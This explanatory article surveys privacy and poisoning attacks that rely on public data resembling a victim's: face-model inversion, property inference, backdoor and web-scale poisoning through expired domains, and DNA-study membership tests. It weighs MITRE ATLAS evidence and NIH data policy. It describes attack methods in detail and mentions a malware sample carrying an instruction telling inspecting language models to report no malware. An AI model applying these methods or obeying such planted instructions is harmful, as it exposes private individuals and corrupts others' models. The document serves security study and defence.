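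Exact matching can also miss leaks that comparing meanings would reveal. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes research from 2025 that found such leaks when extracting the data developers use to turn a model into an assistant.

A match can also be misleading. The text that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT included lists of countries in alphabetical order, which a capable model might produce without memorising any particular page. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that word-for-word output does not prove memorisation. It measures how likely the model is to produce similar passages from outside the training data, uses those probabilities to set a threshold, and counts a training passage as extracted only if its own probability is above that threshold. This method requires text that closely resembles the training data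 but that the model has never seen, which WikiMIA and the Gutenberg test failed to provide.

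## Can similar data help reconstruct private examples or poison a model?

Unlike a language model, which can repeat its training text, a face recognition model returns only names and scores. But if someone steals the model a company uses to admit its staff, they may still be able to work backwards from the scores to a picture of a particular employee, even without any of the training photographs. Researchers call this model inversion. Most of these attacks need the model's weights and public photographs of other people.

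### Searching among realistic faces

The simplest way to invert the model is to start with random pixels and adjust them until the model outputs a high score for the employee's identity. On a modern neural network, this usually produces a meaningless pattern that still scores high, because training on faces does not constrain the model's scores for other images.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, used public photographs to restrict the search to realistic faces. Their attacker first trains a generative adversarial network, which has two parts. The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into an image, and the discriminator, *D*, scores how real the image looks. The photographs need no labels and don't have to show any of the employees. The attacker then looks for the list of numbers that will

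minimise −*D*(*G*(*z*)) − *λ* log *C*(*G*(*z*)),

where *C* is the probability that the stolen model assigns to the employee and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. The first term penalises unrealistic images, and the second penalises images that the model doesn't recognise as the employee. Because the attacker changes only *z*, every image they try is one that the generator can draw.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained each target model on photographs of 1,000 people and the generator on photographs of other people. To score the reconstructions, they trained a separate classifier on the same 1,000 people and counted how often it identified the intended person. It did so for 28% to 46% of the images, depending on the target model, compared with 0.1% for random guessing and 0% for an older attack that used no public data.

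The attack also worked on a model that sorts chest X-rays into seven classes, using a generator trained on X-rays from other classes. The evaluation classifier assigned 71% of the reconstructions to the intended class, compared with 14% for the older attack, which is about chance level.

More accurate target models were generally easier to invert. A model that reliably distinguishes 1,000 faces has learned the distinctive features of each one that the attacker wants to recover. The attack even worked on digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, which doesn't hide what all the images in a class have in common.

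### Public faces that differ from the private ones

Zhang and colleagues separately varied the public dataset's size and its similarity to the private one. Cutting the number of people in it from 1,000 to 100 lowered the attack's success rate by only six or seven percentage points. Replacing it with PubFig83, another set of celebrity photographs in which more people wear sunglasses, lowered the rate from 77–81% to 48–56%. They then rotated the PubFig83 photographs to level the eyes and cropped out the backgrounds, which raised the rate to 66–70%. Much of the drop therefore came from how the photographs were framed, which an attacker can correct. All these rates are higher than in the main test, apparently because the attacker here also had a photograph of each person with the middle of the face hidden.

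*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) presents an inversion attack designed to work despite such differences. The attacker downloads a ready-made face generator and can reuse it against many face recognition models. During the search, the attacker crops each generated image to look more like the victim's photographs, and also crops it at random so that the result doesn't depend on one framing. After the search, the attacker keeps the images whose scores stay high under further random changes.

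In most of the tests, the generator was trained on FFHQ, a set of Flickr portraits that show the whole head and the background. The private photographs, from the celebrity collections CelebA and FaceScrub, show little besides the face. An evaluation classifier recognised 88.5% of the reconstructions from one model trained on FaceScrub, compared with 13.1% for Zhang and colleagues' attack using the same public data.

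Struppek and colleagues also tried a much larger mismatch, using a generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks. The table gives the range of success rates across three target models.

| Private photographs | Generator trained on FFHQ | Generator trained on MetFaces |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 93% to 95% | 73% to 80% |
| CelebA | 73% to 83% | 31% to 40% |

The researchers think the art collection was too uniform. A generator can't produce a feature missing from its training data, however long the attacker searches.

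A mismatch also weakened a different kind of inversion in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025). In collaborative inference, a device such as a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who intercepts that result can train another network to reconstruct the original picture from it. When the network was split at one late point, this still worked fairly well on handwritten digits if the attacker had trained on digits from the same collection. The reconstructions were much worse when the attacker had trained on handwriting from two other collections, one of them Japanese.

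### Does the reconstructed face come from the victim's data?

A generator can produce convincing faces of people who don't exist, so a realistic image doesn't prove that the target model leaked anything. Zhang and colleagues tested for leakage with a control that used the public data but not the target model. The evaluation classifier matched none of the control's images to the intended person, so the identifying information must have come from the target model.

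The control, which used public data alone, did better when the attacker already had a photograph with the middle of the face hidden. It produced a recognisable face 34% of the time, and using the target model raised this to between 78% and 82%. Quoting only the higher figure would overstate how much the model had leaked.

Both comparisons rely on a classifier to decide whether a face matches. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that these classifiers accept many faces that look nothing like the person. The attacker's search can settle on features that raise the target's score without producing a likeness. Because the evaluation classifier was trained on the same photographs as the target, those features often mislead it too, just as evasion attacks transfer between similar models. Of the reconstructions that did not resemble the intended person, one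 evaluation classifier still identified 89% as that person. It made the equivalent mistake on fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers.

They therefore used Gemini 2.0, a Google model that handles text and images, to re-score 27 combinations of attack, target and data. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. The table includes two later attacks, IFGMI and PLGMI, which also search with a generator.

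| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's training data | Recognised by the classifier | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

Similar data matters far more when success is measured with Gemini instead of the classifier. With faces from art, IFGMI lost about a quarter of its success as measured by the classifier, but almost all of it as measured by Gemini. The high success rates that Struppek and colleagues reported with the same art collection may therefore be largely false matches. Ho and colleagues also ran seven comparisons on CelebA in which only the generator's training data changed. Each time, switching from other CelebA faces to FFHQ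 lowered the share of reconstructions that Gemini accepted by 25 to 35 percentage points.

Gemini wrongly accepted 15% to 23% of the reconstructions that human judges had rejected, depending on the comparison, while the usual classifier accepted 44%. Some figures in the last column may therefore still be too high.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, warn of the opposite error. Researchers usually test every defence against the same fixed attack, which may fail for reasons that a real attacker could work around. When Smith and colleagues adapted the attack, the share of recognised reconstructions from FaceScrub models rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. For one defence, it rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The results also depended on the classifier used for evaluation. For one target, a standard classifier recognised 43% of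 the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained one recognised 90% of the same images.

Both findings can be right. A fixed attack can miss faces that a more persistent attacker would recover, and a classifier can accept faces as matches that no person would. Smith and colleagues scored their images only with neural networks, so it is unclear how many of the additional matches look like the person they are meant to show.

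Even a genuine match usually shows what someone looks like in general but doesn't reproduce a specific photograph. In *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how closely attacks reproduced individual training images and found that even the most advanced attack failed on many of them. How much this protects people depends on what a class contains. In a face recognition model, each class is one person, so even a general likeness reveals private information. In the X-ray model, a typical image of a disease may not reveal anything about a particular patient.

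### Inferring a fact about the whole dataset

A property inference attack reveals something about the victim's dataset as a whole. A competitor might want to know whether most of the addiction clinic's patients are women, which the clinic has never published. The competitor draws many training sets from a public health survey, half of them mostly women and half mostly men, and trains a shadow model on each. They send the same test records to all the shadow models and train a classifier to predict from a model's answers which kind of training set it had. Finally, they send those records to the clinic's model and give its answers to the classifier.

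The survey has to resemble the clinic's data in other respects. If the clinic's patients are older than the people in the survey, their age will also affect the model's answers, and the competitor could mistake this for an effect of sex. But the competitor doesn't need to start with a patient's record, as they would for membership inference.

### Predicting what poisoned examples will do

A poisoner can usually add only a few examples to the victim's training set and can't see the other examples, even though those largely determine how the added ones will affect the model.

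Suppose a spammer wants an email provider's filter to block a rival shop's newsletter. In this simplified example, the filter scores a word by the share of emails containing it that are spam. The shop's name appears in 10 legitimate emails in the spammer's own archive, so adding 30 spam messages that mention the shop would raise the share to 75%. But the provider has 1,000 legitimate emails that mention it, so the same 30 messages raise the share to only about 3%. The spammer would need 3,000 messages to reach 75%, and could have estimated this in advance with a more representative archive.

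Suciu and colleagues designed a poisoning attack called StingRay for attackers with such incomplete knowledge. It aims to make the victim's model misclassify a specific input that the attacker can't alter, such as a competitor's harmless app that the attacker wants a malware detector to block. The attacker doesn't control the labels either. A malware author can submit a file to a security company, but the company's engineers decide whether to label it malicious.

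The poison also has to go unnoticed. Each poisoned example must look ordinary, and together they must cause few other errors, or the victim might investigate. Suciu and colleagues measure this side effect by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's. If accuracy fell from 98% to 97%, the ratio would be about 0.99. The attacker has to use a surrogate model to estimate both the side effect and the attack's chance of success, so a poor auxiliary dataset can make either estimate wrong.

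StingRay worked against four applications that together used three learning algorithms. It also got past two existing defences and a third that the researchers adapted to stop attacks on a single input.

### Planting a backdoor with examples from one class

Some attackers poison training data to install a backdoor, which makes a model give an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied how little of the training data the attacker needs to know.

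A company might train a face recognition model on photographs sent in by its users. A malicious user can alter their own photographs but doesn't know who the other users are. They can collect faces from the internet, but these will show different people, perhaps in different lighting and against different backgrounds. Earlier backdoor attacks that kept correct labels generally required data from the other classes, or a model trained on that data. In Zeng and colleagues' attack, the attacker has only examples from the class that the trigger should make the model predict, plus public images from unrelated classes. The attacker uses these to build a surrogate model and design the trigger.

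The researchers tested the attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 training images in 200 classes. They altered 50 of the images (0.05%) and left the labels correct, so a person checking them would see nothing wrong. When they added the trigger to test images from any class, the model assigned 85.81% of them to the attacker's chosen class. With the same number of altered images, earlier attacks of this kind reached 1.72%, even when the attacker knew the full training set.

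Earlier attackers picked an arbitrary trigger, and the model needed many examples to associate it with the chosen class. Zeng and colleagues' trigger consists of features already associated with that class, so the model needs far fewer examples. For the same reason, the attacker doesn't need examples from the victim's other classes.

Several popular defences failed to stop the attack reliably. One detected the basic version but missed a modified one. Zeng and colleagues found that the trigger's features were as persistent as the real features of the class, so attempts to remove the trigger damaged the model's accuracy first. However, the attacker has to supply 50 images, which is a tiny share of the whole dataset but a tenth of the 500 images in one Tiny-ImageNet class.

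### Buying the links in a public dataset

An attacker who has designed a poison still has to get it into the victim's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that some public datasets make this easy. Many image collections are too large to distribute, or raise copyright or privacy problems, so their publishers release only a list of links with a caption or name for each image. Users then download the images from the original sites.

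Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them and put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and later users find different content at the same link. The attacker doesn't have to guess what the victim's data looks like, because the publisher's list gives the exact addresses the victim will visit. The attacker can't change the captions, but they show how each image will be labelled.

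The table shows what Carlini and colleagues found for five of the datasets. They checked the domains in 2022, and the last two columns are minimum estimates.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
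| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired links, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Controlling 0.01% of COYO-700M or LAION-400M would have cost about $60 a year.

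The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests to find out whether people still downloaded the images. They hosted no images on the domains and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about one in every 400,000, and trained a model on it. The poisoned images made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another version, they made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. These attackers could select links by caption, so they didn't need to control much of the dataset.

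Public schedules can also help an attacker. Wikipedia releases complete copies of its articles at set times, and many developers train language models on them. Someone who vandalises an article shortly before Wikipedia copies it may get the false text into the release, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles, ignoring Wikipedia's limits on suspicious accounts.

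The researchers warned the maintainers and suggested adding a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. A downloader can recalculate the code and discard any image that doesn't match. Conceptual Captions 3M, its 12-million-image successor and four LAION datasets now include these hashes, and the researchers added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. The hashes protect only users who check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the download scripts people used for those datasets ignored them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

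The check also discards many harmless images, because websites may resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A check that allowed small changes would keep more harmless images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it.

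## Do attackers outside research do this?

Researchers or security companies carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. The main exception is the alleged copying of commercial language models, but none of the accounts of that copying traces the prompts to a public dataset. A spammer could train a private filter on public email archives, but that doesn't mean any spammer has.

MITRE ATLAS (2026) rates each technique by the evidence that someone has used it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in academic research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *secure ai v2 release* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that MITRE has added a filter for these ratings.

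In its July 2026 release, MITRE ATLAS rates "Datasets" as Demonstrated and its parent technique, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, as Realized. The parent also covers public models and configuration files, so its higher rating doesn't mean that criminals have used public datasets. ATLAS doesn't name the incident behind that rating.

One candidate is a 2020 incident at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Clearview had misconfigured its private code repository so that anyone could register an account. A researcher from the security company spiderSilk got in and found keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. The case study says only that adversaries "could have downloaded training data". The incident involved no criminal and no public dataset, so it would be weak support for the rating.

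### Six exercises

PromptRiskDB's *Datasets*, a third-party copy of the entry from May 2026, lists six case studies for the sub-technique, and all are exercises. The official July release still links all six.

| Year | Who carried it out | Target | Role of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Researchers at Brown University | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Training a replica |
| 2020 | Palo Alto Networks | Its own detector of malware traffic | Training a surrogate |
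| 2020 | MITRE's AI red team | A commercial face identification service | Training a surrogate |
| 2020 | Researchers at UC Berkeley | Google, Bing and Systran translation | Sentences to send to the services, whose answers trained the copies |
| 2021 | Kaspersky | Its own malware detector | Files for the detector to label, then training a surrogate |
| 2024 | Researchers from Google, ETH Zurich and other organisations | Ten large public datasets | Finding expired domains to buy |

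Only the face identification and translation exercises used similar data against someone else's live service. Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky attacked their own products, and the Brown researchers copied a model that OpenAI had not yet fully released. The last exercise targeted the dataset itself, so it didn't need to resemble anything else.

Palo Alto Networks' exercise is a good example of the evidence for "Demonstrated". Malware on an infected computer often contacts its operator for instructions, and the company's detector looks for this traffic in web requests. The team built their surrogate from a design in a published paper. To train the surrogate, they acquired a dataset of about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious request headers, the lines of technical information sent with a request.

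The trained surrogate detected about 99% of the malicious headers and raised a false alarm on about 0.01% of the harmless ones. It classified a header from known malware as malicious with more than 99% confidence. The team then removed fields that malware doesn't usually need, such as the one that controls caching, which left the malware able to communicate. They queried the model with the altered headers and adjusted them until it classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence.

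This case study is weaker evidence about outsiders than it first appears. MITRE ATLAS doesn't give the source of the headers, and someone outside the security industry would probably struggle to collect 27 million malicious ones. It's also unclear whether the team sent its trial headers to the surrogate or to the company's detector. If the team sent them to the detector, the surrogate may have contributed little to the final result.

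MITRE's own red team was closer to a real attacker's position. The team used a valid account to query the face identification service and find out which people it could recognise. They then collected representative open-source data, trained a surrogate and used it to design a visual pattern that would still work after changes such as a different viewing angle. They printed the pattern and placed it in front of the system, which misidentified people as the team had intended. The case study gives no success rate and doesn't compare the pattern with one designed without a surrogate.

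The count of six probably leaves out some relevant exercises. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security attacked Proofpoint's email filter, much like the spammer in the opening example. The filter left its scores in email headers, so the researchers sent many emails through it, trained a copy on the scores and used the copy to write malicious emails that got past the real filter. MITRE ATLAS records the copying but does not link the case to "Datasets", although the researchers needed a supply of emails.

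Another Palo Alto Networks exercise used about 50 million web addresses generated by 64 families of malware. The team tested altered versions of these addresses on a public detector, then evaded the company's own detector. MITRE linked this case to the parent technique instead. Even with both cases added, the list would contain only exercises.

### What known attackers do instead

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the sceptical case in a 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked across industry and academia and could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to prepare a real attack.

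*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that gradient attacks are impractical there because attackers can't see the deployed model's gradients, outsiders can't normally query the model, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, which limits what an attacker can change. According to the paper, simple, blind alterations are more practical because they require no knowledge of the model.

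A surrogate weakens the first two reasons, but the third still applies. The paper also proposes a defence that takes few resources, and it uses the rarity of gradient attacks to argue against defences that take more. This creates an incentive to stress how rare those attacks are.

Attackers can also use similar data without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could use fuzzing, which means making random changes and keeping those that work best. A spammer could use a public archive as an auxiliary dataset, train a surrogate filter on it, and try random rewordings against that filter. Even if no real attacker has ever computed a gradient, some may have used similar data in this way.

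The actions of known attackers are a better test. About a quarter of the 68 case studies in MITRE ATLAS are incidents, and in several of these, people got past a machine learning system. One comes from the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into entering their passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers, including one that looks for pages imitating a known brand.

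Norton Research Group, which reported the incident, found that attackers had altered the logos on their pages in simple ways. The most common were changing the style of the company name (25 cases), blurring the logo (23) and cropping the image (20). The pages got past the classifier meant to detect imitated brands, but other parts of the system flagged them. An attacker can blur a logo without a dataset or a surrogate, and nothing in the case study suggests that these attackers had either.

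However, the sample may over-represent clumsy attackers, because the researchers found these pages in the logs of a system that had caught them. A more careful attacker would be more likely to produce a page that fooled every component, and such a page would have been harder to recognise as phishing afterwards.

Other attackers deceived face recognition systems by showing them a matching face. In a scheme that began in 2018, two people in China bought photographs of victims on a black market and used software to turn the photographs into videos with movements such as blinking. They played the videos to the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service and fraudulently collected $77 million. In California, a man made fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig in the selfie that an identity check compared with the licence. He filed at least 180 false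 claims for unemployment benefits and received at least $3.4 million.

Neither scheme required the attackers to find a weakness in a classifier through a surrogate. The Shanghai attackers needed pictures of particular victims, so a large collection of other people's faces would not have helped. These cases support the sceptics because they suggest that attackers can make a lot of money with easier methods, but they don't show what an attacker would do if those methods stopped working.

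### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

Seven of the incidents in MITRE ATLAS date from 2025 or 2026. Five of them involve malicious software packages, AI models with hidden malware, or hackers using AI services to run their operations. None of these five required data like the victim's.

The sixth is an attempt at evasion. In June 2025, the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing an instruction for any language model inspecting it to report no malware. The instruction failed on the models Check Point tested. The attempt is still evidence that malware authors have begun to target AI detectors, but writing such an instruction doesn't require a sample of the model's training data.

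The seventh is the distillation of Claude that Anthropic alleges. If the allegation is true, organisations outside research do copy models on a large scale. The evidence for real-world extraction is therefore stronger than the evidence for evasion with a surrogate.

No case study in the catalogue, whether an incident or an exercise, describes membership inference or model inversion. This gap may partly reflect which attacks red teams choose to test. The catalogue therefore has no demonstration of either attack on a realistic system to compare with the laboratory results.

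### How much does the lack of reports prove?

A victim usually sees only the last step of an attack prepared offline. If a spammer's message gets through, the email provider may never notice. If a user reports it, the provider learns that its filter made a mistake, but can't tell from the message whether the spammer used a surrogate or guessed. A company that works out what happened has little reason to publish it, since that would reveal the weakness to other attackers.

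Even a published incident can take years to reach the catalogue. The phishing incident dates from December 2022, but MITRE did not add it until September 2025.

How much we can infer from the lack of reports depends on how often such attacks would become public. Suppose each attack had a 1% chance of being detected, correctly explained and published. The chance of seeing no reports would be about 60% if there had been 50 attacks, and less than 1% if there had been 500. The 1% figure is only an assumption, but under it the lack of reports would be good evidence against hundreds of attacks and poor evidence against a few dozen.

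*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a study of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, suggests that attackers also have few opportunities because companies grant little access to their AI models. This seriously hinders attacks that need many queries, but it matters much less to a spammer who works offline.

Asking companies whether anyone has attacked them would help only a little. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues, asked practitioners about several attacks, including poisoning and membership inference. It also included an implausible one, in which altered training data deletes the model, apparently to catch careless answers. But even careful respondents can't report attacks they never noticed.

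The most convincing evidence would come from attackers' own files or messages. If police seized a spammer's computer and found a public email archive, a filter trained on it, and drafts scored by that filter, there would be little doubt about the method. Leaked messages from a criminal group could provide similar evidence.

Security companies could also train surrogates on the public datasets an attacker would most likely have used, then test whether the malicious inputs they have caught fool those surrogates more often than inputs with random changes of the same size. A large difference would suggest that the attacker used a similar surrogate, though some changes made by hand also fool many models. Matching the result to the dataset host's download records, if the host kept them, would strengthen the case.

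## What does a dataset publisher put at risk, and which controls help?

Suppose the employer who wanted to know whether a job applicant had attended the addiction clinic trains shadow models on a university's published health survey. Everyone in the survey agreed to its publication, and the university removed their names and addresses first. The survey can still put three groups at risk.

The people in the survey are most obviously at risk, because someone might recognise a participant from an unusual combination of age, weight and illness. The clinic's patients are at risk too, even if none of them took part, because the survey helps the employer work out how the clinic's model would treat a record it wasn't trained on. The survey also puts owners of models trained on similar data at risk. For example, a competitor could send the survey records to the clinic's model and train a copy on its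 outputs.

Consent and anonymisation protect only the people in the survey. The university couldn't have asked the clinic's patients for permission, because it didn't know who they were. Removing names from the survey doesn't protect the patients either, because shadow models learn from the relationships between age, weight and blood pressure, not names. Medical researchers need the same relationships, so a good publisher tries to preserve them.

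### How much does one more dataset add?

The survey helps the employer only if it is better than the data the employer could already get. The marginal effect of a release is the difference between what attackers can do with it and what they could do without it.

The security company Sophos published about 10 million malicious programs in 2020. Its researchers accept in *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) that a skilled attacker might learn something from the files, but argue that attackers have easier, faster and cheaper sources. That is plausible for malware. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) report in *EMBER2024* that VirusShare, a public archive, had 41,680,896 malicious files available for download.

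Harmless programs are harder to find than malware. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of malware detectors, set out to recreate a dataset whose creators had published the files' hashes but not the files. It found the malicious files by looking up their hashes in VirusShare, but there was no similar archive of harmless files, so it had to collect new ones. A surrogate detector must be trained on both kinds of file, so a modest collection of harmless business software might help an attacker more than another ten million pieces of malware.

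The size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much its release adds to what an attacker can already do. Zarifzadeh and colleagues' membership attack needed only a few hundred population samples. The face reconstructions that Ho and colleagues checked were much more convincing when the public photographs came from the same source as the victim's training data. An attacker who already has one general health survey probably gains little from another, but might gain a lot from a few hundred records of people treated for alcohol addiction.

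The argument that similar records are already public is weaker when many publishers use it, because the records each hospital points to may include ones that other hospitals released for the same reason. Attackers can also combine datasets, so a release that adds little by itself may supply a detail they were missing.

### How public DNA data exposed people in published averages

In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to decide what to do about data it had already published. The data came from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of positions where people commonly differ. Each position usually has two variants, A and B. Everyone has two copies of each position, so a person's share of A is 0, 0.5 or 1. Many studies published only the average share of A among their participants, partly to hide individual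 results.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008) that a study's averages can reveal whether a person took part. Their test requires the person's DNA profile, the study's averages, and averages for a reference population of similar ancestry, which can come from a public database. The reference population is an auxiliary dataset that, like the "out" models in LiRA, shows roughly what to expect if the person did not take part.

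At each position, the test measures how far the person's share of A is from the reference population's and how far it is from the study's. It then subtracts the distance to the study from the distance to the reference population. If *Y* is the person's share, *Pop* the reference population's and *M* the study's, the result is

*D* = |*Y* − *Pop*| − |*Y* − *M*|.

*D* is positive when the person is closer to the study. The test statistic, *T*, is the average of *D* over all *s* positions, divided by its standard error:

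*T* = mean(*D*) / (SD(*D*) / √*s*).

If the person did not take part, *T* should be close to zero. A large positive value suggests that they did.

Suppose 30% of the reference population's copies are A and the person has two copies of A. If they are one of 100 participants in a study, they raise the study's expected share of A from 30% to 30.7%, so *D* is 0.007. Chance differences between the other participants and the reference population would usually be several times larger, but their direction is random, while the person always pulls the study's average towards their own DNA. Averaging over 500,000 positions would shrink the random part about 700-fold if the positions varied independently. People often inherit neighbouring positions together, so the real improvement is smaller. Even so, in Homer and colleagues' simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough to detect people who had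 contributed between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA.

Homer and colleagues also mixed real DNA in the laboratory. In mixtures of more than 40 people, the test produced no false positives and identified every contributor they looked for, including some who supplied less than 1% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged the contributors' relatives. An attacker could therefore use a mother's DNA profile to find out whether her son took part in a study, even if the son never shared his own.

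These conditions favoured the test. The reference population came from the same collection of volunteers as the people under test, so their ancestry matched closely. The non-members also appear to have been the same people who made up the reference population, which would make false positives less likely. Each mixture had only about 40 non-members, too few to show a false positive rate as low as 0.1%.

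If the reference population is poorly matched, the test may detect ancestry instead of participation. For example, if a study recruited only Finns and the reference population came from all over Europe, a Finn who never took part could still look closer to the study's participants. Homer and colleagues recommend matching the ancestry or using positions that vary little between populations.

### NIH closes the data and opens it again

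One of the researchers, David Craig, told NIH about the result before publication. On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared, NIH removed the averages for individual studies from the public part of its databases, according to an NIH fact sheet (2008). The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access* reports that the Wellcome Trust in Britain and the Broad Institute in the US also withdrew such data. Researchers who wanted NIH's averages now had to apply, pass a review and accept conditions on their use, according to Open Access News (2008).

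NIH did not think anyone had necessarily exploited the weakness. Elizabeth Nabel, who co-chaired the body overseeing this data, told a reporter that the likelihood of a privacy violation was "quite low" but that NIH wanted to be cautious, in remarks reproduced by Open Access News (2008). Most participants had signed consent forms after researchers promised to keep their information private. In *Protecting Aggregate Genomic Data*, Zerhouni and Nabel (2008) then invited other scientists to help work out the policy.

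NIH reopened most of the averages ten years later, when Green (2018) announced in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that summary results from most NIH-supported studies would be available without restriction. The restriction had made it harder to use these results, for example to check how common a variant is in different populations when interpreting a patient's genetic test. After consulting researchers and the public, NIH's genome institute (NHGRI) concluded in *Access to Genomic Summary Results* that open access offered large potential benefits at low risk to privacy.

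NIH kept an exception for studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. Institutions had six months to ask NIH to keep the results of older studies restricted, according to guidance from UC Irvine (2018). The exception makes sense because the harm depends on what participation reveals. An employer could learn of a diagnosis by finding out that someone was a patient in an addiction study, but would learn little from their participation in a study of ordinary blood pressure.

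DNA data about individuals has remained under tighter control, and NIH has extended that control to generative AI models. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled data as a derivative of that data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they may not keep it after the project ends. They also may not enter controlled data into public AI tools. A companion NIH notice explains that such models may memorise and leak their training data. The notices describe these rules as temporary while NIH prepares further guidance. In the meantime, outside researchers can't examine or build on the models.

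In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy covering genomic data, personal health data, images of faces and several other types of data. People could share these openly only if participants had explicitly agreed to this and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it. For other data, the proposed criteria include the possibility of harm to a group. That criterion comes closest to protecting people outside the dataset, but none of the criteria covers the risk that a release would help someone attack a model trained on similar private data.

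AMIA (2026), an association of health informatics specialists, asked for a more flexible approach. It argues that the risk of identifying someone increasingly depends on what other data people can link to the release and what tools they have. The marginal effect depends on the same things, so a list of data types can only approximate it.

### Registration and gated access

Registration requires users to identify themselves before they download a dataset. It may deter casual misuse, and it gives the publisher a record to consult after an attack. But a spammer can register under a false name, and MITRE's *Acquire Public AI Artifacts* notes that attackers may set up accounts to get data. For controlled access, NIH's proposal would require a repository to check each applicant's identity, review the request before granting access, meet security standards, and restrict sharing with certain countries;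 registration alone would not count.

Reviewing access requests can protect all three groups because it limits who gets the data. An employer, for example, would struggle to justify requesting an addiction survey. But once a reviewer has approved someone, that person can train shadow models as privately as anyone who downloaded a public file. A contract may forbid this, but the publisher still has to detect breaches. According to NIH's proposal, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that NIH develop procedures to proactively monitor whether researchers complied with its data management and security rules.

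The benefit of gating is hard to measure because a publisher can count rejected applications but not the attacks that would have followed. The burden is easier to see. COGR (2024), an association of research institutions, published a summary of at least 17 pages to help its members understand updated NIH security requirements. AMIA warns that rigid standards would burden institutions with few resources. Gating is therefore easiest to justify when the data is sensitive and has no close public substitute. If the employer can download an equivalent survey elsewhere, a review inconveniences honest researchers without preventing the attack.

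### Withdrawing a dataset

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined what happened to two image datasets after their creators withdrew them in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC contained video recorded on Duke University's campus. Critics had raised ethical concerns about how the creators collected the images and how others used them.

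| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two public sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
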